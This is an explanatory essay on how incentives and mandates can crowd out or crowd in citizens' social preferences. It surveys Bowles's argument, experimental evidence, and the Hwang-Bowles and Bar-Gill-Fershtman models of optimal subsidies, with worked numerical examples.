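# Designing incentives and policies that account for their effects on citizens' preferences

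## What it means for a policy to change preferences

Governments, employers and schools use rewards, penalties and rules to change what people do. Economists who study such policies usually assume that people's preferences, meaning what they care about and how much, stay fixed. On this assumption, a fine or subsidy changes behavior only by making an act more expensive or cheaper. Some economists, along with many psychologists and political theorists, think the same policies can also change the preferences themselves. If so, a policy designer has to predict both how people will respond to the incentives and what they will care about once the policy is in place.

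Two kinds of policy matter here. An *incentive* is a reward, subsidy, fine or tax meant to change behavior by changing its material costs or benefits. A *mandate* is a legal requirement or ban that somebody monitors and enforces.

The economist Thomas Schelling, who worked in the Executive Office of the President in the early 1950s, recalled Friday meetings that ran until eight or nine in the evening, when the chairman would suggest continuing the next morning and nobody would object. After the President ordered overtime pay for Saturday work, the Saturday meetings all but vanished. *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2012) opens its survey of experiments on incentives with this story.

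The pay could have affected the staff through costs and through values. It made a Saturday at the office worth more to them, which should have made them more willing to come. It may also have changed what coming in meant. According to Schelling, people had felt compensated by a sense of accomplishment and of their own importance, and an hourly rate may have made them see the work as a sale of their time. The anecdote alone proves little, because overtime also made Saturday meetings expensive for the office that called them, and a chairman with a budget might have stopped suggesting them even if nobody's motives had changed.

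### Separability

*Social preferences* are motives beyond one's own material gain, such as altruism, reciprocity (repaying kindness with kindness and harm with harm), pleasure in helping and a sense of duty. Economists have seldom denied that these motives exist, but they have usually assumed, mostly without saying so, that the effects of incentives and social preferences add up without affecting each other. Under this assumption, called *separability*, a subsidy increases a devoted citizen's effort by as much as an indifferent citizen's.

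The assumption is convenient because it lets a designer work out the effect of a subsidy without knowing anything about citizens' values. Brookings' *More virtuous than we think*, a review of work by the economist Samuel Bowles, grants that the assumption is valid as long as the incentive doesn't change the weight of social motives.

A study of cadets at the West Point military academy illustrates how motives can fail to add up. *Machiavelli's Mistake*, Bowles's 2014 draft of *The Moral Economy* (2016), describes how Amy Wrzesniewski, Barry Schwartz and colleagues followed 11,320 cadets. The academy had recorded the cadets' reasons for applying when they entered. Some reasons were intrinsic, such as wanting to be an army officer, and others were instrumental, such as wanting a better job later. Stronger instrumental motives went with a better chance of becoming a commissioned officer among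 cadets with very weak intrinsic motives, but with a worse chance among those with middling or strong ones. Under separability, the relationship would have been the same for all cadets. The finding is a correlation involving motives that cadets brought with them, and no policy changed, so it shows only that the two kinds of motive can interfere with each other.

### The knave maxim

The advice to design laws as if people were selfish is older than economics. In the early sixteenth century, Machiavelli wrote in *Discourses on the first Ten (Books) of Titus Livius* that whoever founds a republic must presuppose that all men are bad, and that laws make them good. His example was Rome, where the nobles treated the common people decently while they feared the exiled Tarquin kings and turned on them once the Tarquins were dead. Bowles takes this to mean that the right laws lead people with ordinary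 motives to act as if they were good, not that laws improve their character. Machiavelli added that no law is necessary where something works well by itself, but that law becomes necessary when good custom is lacking. He saw law as a response to the failure of custom, and did not consider in this passage whether law might contribute to that failure.

Two centuries later Hume, in *Of the Independency of Parliament*, credited "political writers" with the maxim that anyone designing a system of government should suppose every man a knave who acts only from private interest. He thought the maxim just in politics although "false in fact". He explained this by arguing that people are less honest in public life than in private life, because a party man can count on his own side's approval and soon learns to ignore the other side, and because a selfish majority determines how the whole senate acts.

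Hume was writing about how to divide power among rulers, not how to fine citizens for littering. The best-known modern defense also concerns people in power. According to The Freeman's *Is Every Man a Knave?*, Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued for treating politicians as knaves because even a few acts of knavery in office can do great damage. That reasoning applies much less to a household deciding whether to sort its rubbish.

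Economists extended the maxim to citizens in general. Bowles traces it through Bernard Mandeville, who claimed in the early eighteenth century that a skillful politician could turn private vices into public benefits, and Adam Smith, who explained how competitive markets might do so without the politician. Jeremy Bentham advised making it each man's interest to do his duty. John Stuart Mill limited political economy to the study of man as a being who desires wealth, and admitted that this was "an arbitrary definition of man". In the early twentieth century Alfred Marshall and Arthur Pigou gave the idea its textbook form, in which taxing a firm for the harm it does to others and subsidizing it for the benefits leads a selfish owner to act as if those effects mattered to him. The latest stage is mechanism design, the modern field of designing rules for self-interested participants.

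Most of these writers knew that people have motives other than self-interest. In Bowles's view, they overlooked the possibility that policies built on self-interest would affect those other motives. Kenneth Arrow raised the question in 1972, when he asked why creating a market for blood should reduce donors' altruism. He called it an empirical matter, and for some time few economists pursued it.

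### Bowles's argument

Bowles (2008), in *Policies Designed for Self-Interested Citizens May Undermine "The Moral Sentiments"*, makes the case briefly, and the book expands it. He first claims that many people have social preferences. Much of the evidence comes from the *public goods game*, an experiment in which each player gains by keeping money but the group gains if everyone contributes. Suppose four players put money into a common pot, and the experimenter doubles the total and splits it equally among them. Each dollar contributed then returns fifty cents to the contributor and two dollars to the group as a whole. A purely selfish player would contribute nothing, but many real players contribute something, even when they are anonymous and play only once.

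A policy designer who assumes that every citizen is selfish is wrong about most of them. Fehr and Charness (2024), in *Social Preferences*, bring together studies that sort people into types by how they choose to divide money. The selfish type makes up 29 to 58 percent of student samples, but only 5 to 20 percent of samples from the broader population. Another 8 to 14 percent of people in the broader samples are envious, meaning that they put a negative value on other people's gains.

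Bowles's argument also requires these motives to be useful. Otherwise, destroying them would hardly affect efficiency, because a bigger fine could replace the lost sense of duty. He argues that they are useful because contracts and laws never cover everything. An employer cannot write an enforceable contract for working hard and well, and a lender cannot collect from a borrower who has gambled the loan away. Both must rely partly on honesty and a work ethic, and Bowles sees no prospect of incentives designed well enough to make these unnecessary.

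The next claim is that incentives can weaken social preferences. Bowles reviewed 41 experiments and found that separability commonly failed, usually because incentives undermined ethical motives but in a few cases because they reinforced them. The later survey of fifty studies by Bowles and Polanía-Reyes found much the same. They caution against generalizing to whole economies, because the games all involve sharing or cooperation, where there are social preferences for an incentive to damage. The results don't show how common such damage is in shopping or in cleaning hotel rooms. However, some experiments find more damage among people who start with stronger values. If that holds generally, studies of students, who include more selfish people, will tend to understate the damage.

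Bowles concludes from these claims that policies made for selfish citizens can make citizens more selfish. He quotes the economist Bruno Frey's warning that a constitution for knaves may produce knaves. This effect can be hard to detect because it makes the original assumption look correct. An official who assumes that people respond only to money introduces a fine, the fine weakens their sense of duty, and the official then observes people who respond only to money. Kranton (2019), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, a review of the published book, compares Bowles's argument with Robert Lucas's 1976 critique of macroeconomic forecasting. Lucas pointed out that forecasts fitted to people's behavior under an old policy go wrong because a new policy changes their beliefs, and Bowles makes the same point about preferences.

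None of this is an argument against incentives in general. Bowles argues that the problem may be less the money than what people infer from it. They may conclude that the person who set the incentive is greedy or distrusts them, or that the act is now acceptable for anyone willing to pay. People can therefore see the same sum as a bribe or a bonus. One reaction of this kind is *control aversion*, where people are less willing to do something because it is enforced. It applies to mandates at least as naturally as to payments.

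If the problem is the message an incentive sends, a designer may be able to change the message and keep the incentive, as Bowles recommends. The idea is attractive but hard to test, because almost any result will fit some story about what people took the incentive to mean unless the experimenter deliberately varies that meaning. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes concede that few of their studies set out to identify causes, and Kranton complains that the mechanism remains largely hidden and that Bowles's book gives lawmakers little guidance.

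### Crowding out and backfiring

*Crowding out* occurs when an incentive or mandate weakens social preferences, so the policy achieves less than it would through its material effect alone. *Crowding in* occurs when the policy strengthens social preferences and so achieves more than it would through that effect alone. Neither term indicates whether the behavior rose or fell.

Suppose that residents of a town spend an average of 10 hours a month looking after a park, and the town starts to pay them. If the payment changed only the cost of helping and not the residents' values, the average would rise by 6 hours. The total change also depends on how the payment affects their values.

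| Case | Effect through costs | Effect through values | Hours with the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | +6 | 0 | 16 |
| Crowding in | +6 | +2 | 18 |
| Crowding out | +6 | −4 | 12 |
| Crowding out so strong that the policy backfires | +6 | −9 | 7 |

If the park gets 12 hours of care, the policy has worked in the sense that this is more than before, but crowding out has still reduced the total by 4 hours. The policy has backfired only if the total is 7 hours. A researcher can detect the backfire by comparing hours before and after the policy. Detecting crowding out in the ordinary case, where care still increases, also requires an estimate of the 16 hours that separability would have produced.

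Laboratory games can provide such an estimate, because the experimenter sets the payoffs and can calculate what a selfish player would do. Bernd Irlenbusch and Gabriele Ruchala had 192 German students play a version of the public goods game in which selfish players would contribute 25 units. Without a bonus, the students contributed 37 units, or 12 more than that. A high bonus for the top contributor in each group raised the selfish level to 50, so under separability the students would have contributed 62, but they contributed 53. The bonus increased contributions by 16 units, but the students now exceeded the selfish level by only 3 units instead of 12.

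Bowles and Polanía-Reyes use the same data to separate two forms of the effect. *Categorical crowding* is a change in social preferences caused by the presence of an incentive, whatever its size. They estimate that having any bonus reduced contributions above the selfish level by 21 percent. *Marginal crowding* is an effect that grows with the size of the incentive. Each extra unit of bonus raised contributions by 0.31 units, about a quarter less than the 0.42 expected under separability. Both figures come from a straight line through only two bonus levels, so they are more useful as an illustration of the method than as general estimates.

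A *naive planner* designs policy assuming separability. In the park example, this planner expects 16 hours, gets 12, and may conclude that residents do not care much about money. A *sophisticated planner* accounts for crowding when choosing the payment, which can lead to a larger or smaller payment.

### During the policy and after it

Crowding out can happen in two ways, which differ in how long the effect lasts. *State-dependent preferences* are motives that vary with the situation, including the incentive in force, and revert when the earlier situation returns. *Endogenous preferences* are learned under a policy and last after it ends.

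Bowles and Polanía-Reyes use their own diet to explain the difference between state-dependent preferences and changed preferences. After moving to Italy, both began to eat far more pasta than they had at home. They may have been following local custom, or they may have acquired a taste for pasta, and nobody could tell which by watching them eat in Italy. If they return to potatoes and arepas once they are back in Santa Fe or Bogotá, the taste was state-dependent, but if they keep eating pasta there, their preferences have changed.

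The park payment works the same way. While it lasts, residents put in 12 hours under either account. If their preferences are state-dependent, they go back to 10 hours when the town stops paying. If they have learned to care less, the 4-hour loss persists and they give only 6, which leaves the town worse off than if it had never paid them.

An experiment that measures behavior only while the incentive is in force can therefore demonstrate crowding out but cannot distinguish between the two. An experiment that also measures behavior after the incentive is withdrawn can provide better evidence. Josef Falkinger and colleagues ran a public goods game with an incentive that worked very well. When those players later played without it, they contributed 26 percent less than players who had never had it. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes consider such results consistent with endogenous preferences, but add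 that other explanations are usually possible. For instance, the players may have come to expect less of one another. Bowles also doubts that a few hours in a laboratory can reveal much about how preferences change, which he likens to acquiring an accent.

Field experiments can impose a real fine on people who know each other, then withdraw it after weeks or months. For example, if parents still arrive late after a day-care center drops its fine for lateness, the fine may have lastingly changed their values. It may also have taught them how little trouble their lateness caused the center, which they would remember after the fine ended.

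Researchers can ask about motives directly in a survey, whereas in an experiment they have to infer them from behavior. A single survey about a proposed payment or mandate records how people feel with that policy in mind, which is a state-dependent response. To find endogenous change, researchers would have to question the same people again after a real policy had been introduced and then withdrawn.

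Comparisons between populations that have lived for decades under different institutions cover the right span of time. If people from each population play the same game differently, and neither institution applies in the game, learned preferences are a reasonable explanation. But people are rarely assigned to institutions at random, and they may have ended up with theirs because of values they already had.

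## Models of the best incentive when incentives weaken values

Two models by the economists Sung-Ha Hwang and Samuel Bowles show that a planner who knows that payments weaken citizens' values should sometimes pay at least as much as a naive planner, who ignores this effect. Richard Titmuss's 1971 study of blood donation had pointed towards paying less, and many later critics of incentives agreed. *Social preferences and public economics* (Bowles and Hwang, 2008) considered only marginal crowding, and *Optimal Incentives with State-Dependent Preferences* (Hwang and Bowles, 2014) added categorical crowding.

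Both models assume state-dependent preferences, so citizens' values recover when the subsidy ends. Hwang and Bowles (2017) identify conditions under which the surprising result also holds when the change in preferences lasts.

### How citizens decide what to give

The 2014 model describes a community of n identical citizens who can give to a shared project. Each chooses an amount a between 0 and 1, and the planner pays a subsidy of s per unit. A citizen's utility, which measures how much the citizen wants an outcome, is

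u = φ(A) − g(a) + sa + v(s)a

A is the total that everyone gives, and φ(A) is the benefit each citizen receives from the project. The cost of giving, g(a), rises faster and faster as the citizen gives more. The term sa is the subsidy the citizen collects. The last term stands for every nonmaterial reason to give, such as duty or pleasure in helping, and v(s) is the strength of these values per unit given. Under separability v would be a fixed number, but here it depends on the subsidy:

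v(s) = λ0 when there is no subsidy

v(s) = λ0(1 + λc + sλm) when there is one

λ0 is the strength of citizens' values without an incentive, λc is the categorical effect of having one, and λm is the marginal effect of making it larger. Negative values of λc and λm mean crowding out and positive values mean crowding in. If λc is −0.5, any subsidy at all, however small, halves citizens' values. If λm is −2, each 0.1 of subsidy removes a fifth of them. Because λ0 multiplies everything, citizens with strong values lose the most, and entirely selfish citizens have nothing to lose.

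A citizen keeps giving until the cost of a further unit equals what that unit brings the citizen:

g′(a) = φ′(A) + s + v(s)

The left side is the cost of giving one more unit. The right side includes the citizen's own share of the extra benefit, the subsidy and the value placed on giving. It leaves out the benefit to other citizens, so people give too little unless their values or the subsidy make up for it. Since all citizens are alike, they give the same amount in equilibrium, where nobody would gain by giving more or less if the others gave the same as before.

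An example with invented numbers makes this easier to follow. Ten citizens each choose how much to give, and every unit is worth 0.1 to each of them, or 1 to the whole community. Giving a units costs a²/2, so the cost of one more unit is simply a. With λ0 at 0.2, each citizen gives

a = 0.1 + s + v(s)

Without a subsidy, each person gives 0.3, of which 0.1 comes from self-interest and 0.2 from values. The community would do best if each person gave 1.

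The same formula implies that crowding out makes moral appeals less effective when a subsidy is in place. Suppose a campaign raises λ0 from 0.2 to 0.3. Each citizen gives 0.1 more without a subsidy, but only 0.05 more if there is a subsidy and λc is −0.5.

### How the planner chooses the subsidy

The planner chooses s to maximize the net benefit per citizen,

φ(na) − g(a) − c(s)

where c(s) is the cost per citizen of administering the subsidy. The payments themselves drop out, because citizens fund through taxes what they receive as subsidies. Administration costs more as the subsidy rises, since a larger payment gives people more reason to exaggerate what they gave.

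In the example, administration costs s²/2 per citizen. The planner should raise the subsidy until the gain from a little more of it equals the extra administrative cost:

(1 + λ0λm) × (1 − a) = s

The first bracket is the extra giving that a unit of subsidy produces. The second is the net benefit of giving another unit, which is the community's benefit of 1 minus the giver's cost, *a*.

A naive planner assumes that λc and λm are zero, chooses a subsidy of 0.35, and expects citizens to give 0.65. If λc is actually −0.5, the subsidy halves citizens' values from 0.2 to 0.1, and they give 0.55. Raising the subsidy further would still increase giving as much as the naive planner expects, because the categorical effect does not depend on the subsidy's size. But since citizens are giving less than expected, another unit costs them less to give, and its net benefit is 0.45 instead of 0.35. The extra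 giving is now worth more than it costs to administer, so a sophisticated planner raises the subsidy to 0.40.

Marginal crowding also lowers giving, but it makes each increase in the subsidy less effective as well. If λm is −2, each unit of subsidy raises giving by only 0.6 units. At the naive planner's subsidy of 0.35, citizens give 0.51, so another unit of giving is worth 0.49. Another unit of subsidy therefore gains 0.6 × 0.49, or 0.29, which is less than its administrative cost of 0.35, so the best subsidy falls to about 0.31.

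| Case | Best subsidy | Given by each citizen | Net benefit per citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 0 | 0.30 | 0.255 |
| Subsidy, no crowding | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.378 |
| Categorical crowding, λc = −0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.340 |
| Marginal crowding, λm = −2 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.320 |

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes compare the planner to a doctor who learns that a treatment is weaker than expected. The doctor may prescribe a stronger dose or give up on the treatment. A stronger dose leaves the patient less healthy than the original dose would have if it had worked as expected. Likewise, the higher subsidy in the table leaves the community worse off than it would be without crowding.

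Setting the subsidy slightly wrong does little harm in this example. With categorical crowding, the naive planner's subsidy of 0.35 yields a net benefit of 0.338, compared with 0.340 for the best subsidy. Both are much better than no subsidy.

Marginal crowding can also justify a larger subsidy, but under narrower conditions. Hwang and Bowles prove that whenever a little marginal crowding raises the best subsidy, a little categorical crowding would too, but the reverse does not hold. In the example, marginal crowding raises the best subsidy if administration is cheap. When administration costs s²/10, the best subsidy is 0.58 without crowding and 0.75 when λm is −2. The subsidy is then large enough for marginal crowding to reduce giving sharply, which makes another unit of giving much more valuable.

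The argument is simplest when the planner has a fixed target. Bowles and Hwang consider a planner who wants a certain share of the population to complete a minimum number of hours of first-aid training. If crowding out halves the effect of each unit of subsidy, the planner must pay twice as much to get someone just short of the minimum to reach it. The required payment keeps growing as crowding out gets worse, until the subsidy has no effect and the planner has to abandon the target or find another way to reach it.

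### When crowding calls for a smaller subsidy or none

The case for a larger subsidy depends on diminishing net returns, meaning that another unit of contribution is worth more when people are giving little. Some projects have increasing returns instead. The first contributions to a dike, for example, achieve little if it keeps out no water until it is nearly finished. If crowding out lowers contributions to such a project, another unit becomes worth less, and the planner should cut the subsidy whether the crowding out is categorical or marginal.

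Bowles and Hwang's simulation has 10,000 citizens and a project with strongly diminishing returns. When marginal crowding destroys 90 percent of the subsidy's effect, the best subsidy rises from 0.671 to 0.769, but each citizen's contribution falls from 0.215 to 0.024, about a ninth of its previous level. With slightly worse crowding, the best subsidy starts to fall, and it reaches zero when the subsidy has no effect left. With constant returns instead, more crowding always lowers the best subsidy.

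A subsidy that reduces giving is never worth using. Marginal crowding is strong enough to make a subsidy reduce giving when λ0λm is below −1, or when λm is below −5 in the ten-citizen example. Categorical crowding makes small subsidies reduce giving, but large ones are still useful. When λc is −0.5, any subsidy below 0.1 results in less giving than no subsidy.

Even a subsidy that increases giving may not be worth its administrative cost. Suppose administration costs 3s²/2 in the example. The best subsidy is then 0.175 without crowding, and it rises to about 0.20 as categorical crowding gets worse. Once λc falls below about −0.54, the best subsidy is zero. At that threshold, a subsidy of about 0.20 still raises each citizen's contribution from 0.30 to 0.39, but the gain only just covers the administrative cost. Hwang and Bowles find the same sudden drop in their own numerical example, at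 about −0.57.

A naive planner makes a bigger mistake here. If λc is −0.8, the naive subsidy of 0.175 leaves a net benefit of 0.219 per citizen, compared with 0.255 without a subsidy. In these examples, whether to have a subsidy matters more than its exact size.

The planner in both models can use only a subsidy. Most governments can also publicize a duty or ask people to help, and Hwang and Bowles accept that this weakens their result. If marginal crowding reduces the effectiveness of the subsidy but not of a publicity campaign, the planner should spend more in total on promoting contributions but shift some of the effort from the subsidy to the campaign. Bowles and Hwang suggest that a legal prohibition may work partly in this way, by declaring an act antisocial and so raising λ0. The result that crowding justifies a larger subsidy is therefore most relevant where further appeals and rules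 would not raise contributions.

A tax has the same problem as the subsidy. Taxing the gap between what someone gives and the ideal amount of 1 rewards each extra unit exactly as a subsidy does, so the algebra is the same. Hwang and Bowles think λc or λm may be more negative under a tax, because people are more likely to see a penalty as a sign of bad intentions.

Another limitation of the 2014 model is that all citizens have the same values and react to the subsidy in the same way. A planner who knew how each person reacted could pay different people different rates, but Bowles and Hwang point out that governments seldom have this information and that paying different rates might be unlawful or politically impossible.

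### Estimating the two kinds of crowding

To use the model, a planner needs estimates of λc and λm. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes estimated them from a public goods game that Irlenbusch and Ruchala ran with German students (*Relative rewards within team-based compensation*, 2008). The students played in groups of four, and each chose a contribution between 0 and 120. In some groups the top contributor won a bonus of 12 or 60, and each of the four members paid a quarter of it.

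| Bonus | Selfish players would give | Expected under separability | Students gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 37.0 | 37.0 |
| Low (12) | 30 | 42.0 | 38.3 |
| High (60) | 50 | 62.0 | 53.1 |

The column for separability adds the students' 12-unit excess without a bonus to each selfish prediction.

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes measured marginal crowding by comparing contributions under the two bonuses. When the bonus rose from 12 to 60, contributions rose by 14.85 units, while selfish players would have raised theirs by 20. The bonus therefore lost 26 percent of its marginal effect, so λ0λm is about −0.26.

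To estimate categorical crowding, they drew a straight line through the results for the two bonuses and extended it back to a bonus just above zero. The line predicts a contribution of 34.55 there, about 2.5 units below the 37.04 that students gave with no bonus. This drop is 21 percent of the 12-unit excess, so λc is about −0.21.

If crowding of this size occurred in the ten-citizen example, the best subsidy would be about 0.35, almost exactly what the naive planner, who ignores crowding, chooses. Categorical crowding raises the best subsidy and marginal crowding lowers it by nearly the same amount. The community would still lose from the crowding.

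Another weakness of the estimates, besides their reliance on two bonus levels, is that the bonus was a prize for outdoing teammates, whereas the model's subsidy pays everyone at the same rate. Irlenbusch and Ruchala attribute the loss of voluntary cooperation under the high bonus to the competition, so a subsidy without a contest might not cause the same loss.

Careless play could also look like crowding out. Someone who picks a number at random between 0 and 120 gives 60 on average, which is far above a selfish level of 25 but only a little above one of 50. If a third of choices were random and the rest were selfish, average contributions would be about 37, 40 and 53 under the three conditions, close to the 37, 38 and 53 that the students gave. The averages alone therefore cannot rule out careless play, though they don't show that it happened.

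Other experiments suggest that λc varies widely and can be positive. James Heyman and Dan Ariely asked people how willing they would be to help a stranger load a sofa into a van. A small payment made them less willing than no payment, while a moderate one made them more willing. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes apply the same method and estimate that the mere presence of payment reduced willingness by 27 percent.

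Juan Camilo Cardenas found the opposite categorical effect among Colombian villagers, who played a game in which they decided how much to take from a shared resource. Selfish players would have taken 8 units each, but the villagers took 4.5. A small fine, with a one-in-five chance of inspection, reduced this to 2.7, and a much larger fine reduced it only to 2.3. The size of the fine hardly mattered, but its presence seems to have strengthened the villagers' restraint. Separability predicts that villagers would take 2.5 units under the small fine, so, as Bowles and Polanía-Reyes point out, an experimenter who had tried only that fine would have concluded that separability held. In fact, crowding in from the fine's presence had roughly canceled the weak response to its size. The result for the large fine is harder to interpret, because separability predicts a negative amount, which the game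 did not allow.

### Why present preferences are a poor guide to a new policy

Lucas's critique of forecasting also applies to a planner who predicts a policy's effects from citizens' present preferences when the policy will change those preferences. In the 2009 version of their survey, subtitled *A Preference-based Lucas Critique of Public Policy*, Bowles and Polanía-Reyes conclude that a planner should choose only among outcomes that citizens would sustain with the preferences they will have under the policy.

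In the ten-citizen example, a planner could measure citizens' existing values (λ0) perfectly before introducing a subsidy and still make this mistake. With λc at −0.5, the planner would predict contributions of 0.65 at a subsidy of 0.35, but actual contributions would be 0.55.

A planner can make the same mistake when deciding whether to remove a subsidy. Suppose a new planner finds the subsidy already in place, sees citizens giving 0.55, and subtracts 0.35 to predict that they would give 0.20 without it. They would actually go back to giving 0.30, because their values would recover. The planner might therefore keep a poor subsidy because they expect giving to fall further than it would.

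A small trial might not reveal the problem either. If the planner raised the subsidy from 0.35 to 0.40, contributions would rise by 0.05, exactly as separability predicts. Only a comparison between having an incentive and having none reveals categorical crowding. Many studies of taxes and subsidies cannot detect it because they look at changes in an existing rate.

Kranton argues that economists should first check whether fixed preferences could explain the experimental results. An incentive might simply tell people how useful or harmful an act is, changing their beliefs but not their values. Lucas's original critique would then be enough to explain the results. The model's formula for v(s) could describe either case because it leaves out the reason for the change. That reason may not matter for predicting behavior while a subsidy lasts, but it does matter for predicting behavior after it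 ends.

The critique also applies to estimates of crowding. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes stress that λc and λm can depend on how a government designs and presents an incentive. A λc of −0.21 from a contest among German students may therefore not hold for a town that pays residents to look after a park, so the town's planner could know that a forecast will be wrong without knowing by how much.

### Whether the planner should count pleasure in giving

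So far the planner has cared about citizens' values only because they affect how much people give. If people also enjoy giving, a subsidy that weakens their values takes away some of that pleasure, and the planner has to decide whether to count this loss. Hwang and Bowles call a planner who ignores it "materialist" and one who counts it "utilitarian". The utilitarian planner, which Bowles and Hwang used in their 2008 model, adds the pleasure of giving, v(s)a, to the project's net benefit.

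The choice changes the best subsidy in the ten-citizen example, with administration again costing s²/2:

| Planner | No crowding | λc = −0.5 | λm = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores pleasure in giving | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Counts pleasure in giving | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.23 |

Without crowding, the utilitarian planner pays a larger subsidy, because each extra unit given also brings the giver pleasure. Under categorical crowding, citizens give less, which makes another unit worth more, but they also enjoy each unit less, and in this example the two effects cancel. Marginal crowding cuts the best subsidy by about half, because each increase in the subsidy reduces the pleasure citizens take in everything they already give. Hwang and Bowles show that a utilitarian planner may still respond to crowding with a larger subsidy, but only if the net returns to giving diminish fast enough to outweigh the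 lost pleasure.

They prefer the materialist planner, though they call their choice plausible and leave the philosophical question open. They argue that the preferences that explain someone's behavior need not be the ones a government should try to satisfy. For example, if a treatment for drug addiction made the drug less exhilarating, few people would count the lost exhilaration against the treatment.

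The comparison with addiction is weak, because an addict's pleasure accompanies something harmful, whereas the planner wants to encourage giving. A better reason for caution is that v(s) covers duty as well as enjoyment. Someone who gives blood out of duty may dislike doing it, and adding v(s)a to that donor's welfare would count pleasure the donor didn't feel.

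## Models of lasting change in preferences

When preferences are state-dependent, a planner can undo the effects of a mistaken subsidy by ending it, because citizens' values then recover. Ending the subsidy is not enough if it has changed what children learn to care about. To study such lasting changes, economists divide a population into types with different values and assume that a type spreads when people of that type do well. A policy changes who does well, and so changes which values the next generation learns. The models define doing well differently, which explains much of the difference in their policy conclusions.

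### How a subsidy affects civic values

Hwang and Bowles (2017), in *Incentives, Socialization, and Civic Preferences*, divide citizens into Civics, who contribute to a public good whatever it costs them, and Non-civics, who contribute only when it pays. The cost of contributing varies from person to person. People admire Civics but can see only who contributes, so the esteem a contributor receives depends on how likely contributors are to be Civics:

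esteem = p / (p + (1 − p)F)

Here p is the share of Civics in the population and F is the share of Non-civics who contribute. A Non-civic contributes if the cost is below the esteem plus any subsidy.

In an invented example, 20 percent of people are Civics and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 2. Without a subsidy, a quarter of Non-civics contribute. Contributors make up 40 percent of people, and half of them are Civics, so esteem is 0.5. A subsidy of 0.1 attracts more Non-civics, which makes contributing weaker evidence of being a Civic, and esteem falls to 0.47. The share of people who contribute rises to 43 percent, but it would have risen to 44 percent if esteem had stayed the same.

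That small loss would vanish with the subsidy. The lasting effect comes through upbringing. Each parent meets one randomly chosen adult of the same generation. If both are of the same type, the parent passes that type on to the child. If they differ, the parent may raise the child as the other type, and the probability of this is proportional to how much better that type does. Schools and other public institutions then convert a fraction m of the remaining Non-civics. The share of Civics after upbringing is

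p′ = p + μp(1 − p)(πC − πN)

and after schooling it is

p″ = p′ + m(1 − p′)

πC and πN are the average payoffs of Civics and Non-civics, including esteem, and μ measures how strongly parents respond to the difference between them. Civics always do worse on average because they contribute even when the cost exceeds what they get back. Without schooling, upbringing would therefore eliminate them. In the example, when μ is 1, the share of Civics stays at 20 percent if schools convert about 10 percent of Non-civics in each generation.

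The subsidy changes a Civic's position relative to a Non-civic in two ways:

| Civics compared with Non-civics | No subsidy | Subsidy of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra esteem | 0.375 | 0.335 |
| Extra material cost | 0.938 | 0.848 |
| Overall disadvantage | 0.563 | 0.513 |

The subsidy lowers the cost of being a Civic, which encourages parents to raise Civics. It also reduces the extra esteem that Civics earn, partly because more Non-civics share in it, and this discourages parents from raising Civics. Hwang and Bowles call the second effect cultural crowding out. In the example, the share of Civics eventually rises to 23 percent, but it would have reached 26 percent if the subsidy had not reduced Civics' esteem advantage.

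These changes are slow. The share of Civics rises by only 0.7 percentage points in the first generation. If the government ended the subsidy after the share of Civics had reached 23 percent, that share would fall by about 0.8 points in the next generation, so the effect on values would long outlast the payments.

Hwang and Bowles prove that the lasting effect is also positive in their model, where a subsidy always increases the share of Civics despite the crowding out. Esteem falls only because the subsidy persuades more Non-civics to contribute, and this loss can never outweigh the material gain. But the result depends on the assumption that a subsidy does no other harm. A subsidy that made Civics feel insulted, or taught children that contributing was a job, could have a worse effect.

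### When the planner should still pay more

The planner has the same goal as in the 2014 model, but a planner who ignores cultural crowding out now expects more Civics than there will be. As before, correcting this mistake can lead to a smaller subsidy. It can also lead to a larger one if the public good has diminishing returns, because an additional Civic is then worth more when there are fewer.

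Hwang and Bowles show that the planner should pay more than one who ignores crowding out if, and only if,

dpN/ds − dp*/ds < σN − σ*

The left side is how much the planner who ignores crowding out overestimates the number of Civics that a slightly larger subsidy would produce. On the right, σ is the increase in the share of Civics needed to justify the larger subsidy. σ is higher when another Civic is worth less, so the right side tends to be large when returns diminish quickly. N marks the values this planner expects, and the asterisk marks the true values.

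The left side can even be negative. Crowding out always reduces the total number of Civics that a subsidy sustains, but an extra unit of subsidy may still add more Civics than it would without crowding out. This could happen if many Non-civics have costs close to the point at which contributing becomes worthwhile.

This planner compares only the final outcomes and ignores the transition, which is a large omission when values shift by less than a percentage point per generation, as in the example. Schooling may also be a better tool than a subsidy. The two are substitutes in the model because both work by converting Non-civics, so a subsidy adds less when schools are more effective.

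### A subsidy that helps free riders spread

In *The Limit of Public Policy*, Bar-Gill and Fershtman (2000) reach a more pessimistic result. In their model, people meet in pairs, and each person decides whether to make an effort that also contributes to a public good. Some people care about status, which they earn by making more effort than average, and others care only about money. Only status seekers can confer status, so status is worth more when there are more of them. Status seekers want other people's respect, although Hwang and Bowles describe them as altruists.

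An example shows how a subsidy can backfire. Each person in a pair earns 3 if both make an effort and 2 if neither does. If only one does, that person earns 0 and the other earns 4. Effort also brings a status seeker respect worth 4 times the share of status seekers in the population. Half the population are status seekers at first, so respect is worth 2, exactly what a status seeker loses by making an effort when paired with a free rider. Status seekers make an effort a quarter of the time when paired with a free rider, and always when paired with each other.

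| Stage | Status seekers | People making an effort |
|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 50% | 31% |
| Soon after a subsidy of 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Long run with the subsidy | 38% | 22% |

The subsidy leads status seekers to always make an effort with free riders. Contributions jump, but free riders gain most because they earn 4 at the status seekers' expense. Bar-Gill and Fershtman assume that types spread according to money alone. Free riders therefore multiply until there are so few status seekers that respect plus the subsidy is again worth only 2. Fewer people then make an effort than before the subsidy.

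Ending the subsidy would not help at first. Respect alone would be worth only 1.5, so status seekers would stop making an effort with free riders. At most 14 percent of the population would contribute until status seekers became more common again.

*Public Policy with Endogenous Preferences* (Bar-Gill and Fershtman 2004, published in a journal in 2005), a later version of the paper, keeps the main result but allows that changes in preferences can also make a policy more effective. The result is also fragile in other ways. Even a tiny subsidy causes the initial jump because status seekers were exactly indifferent beforehand, which the 2000 version attributes to its deliberately simple framework. A large enough subsidy would make everyone contribute, though raising the money might cost too much.

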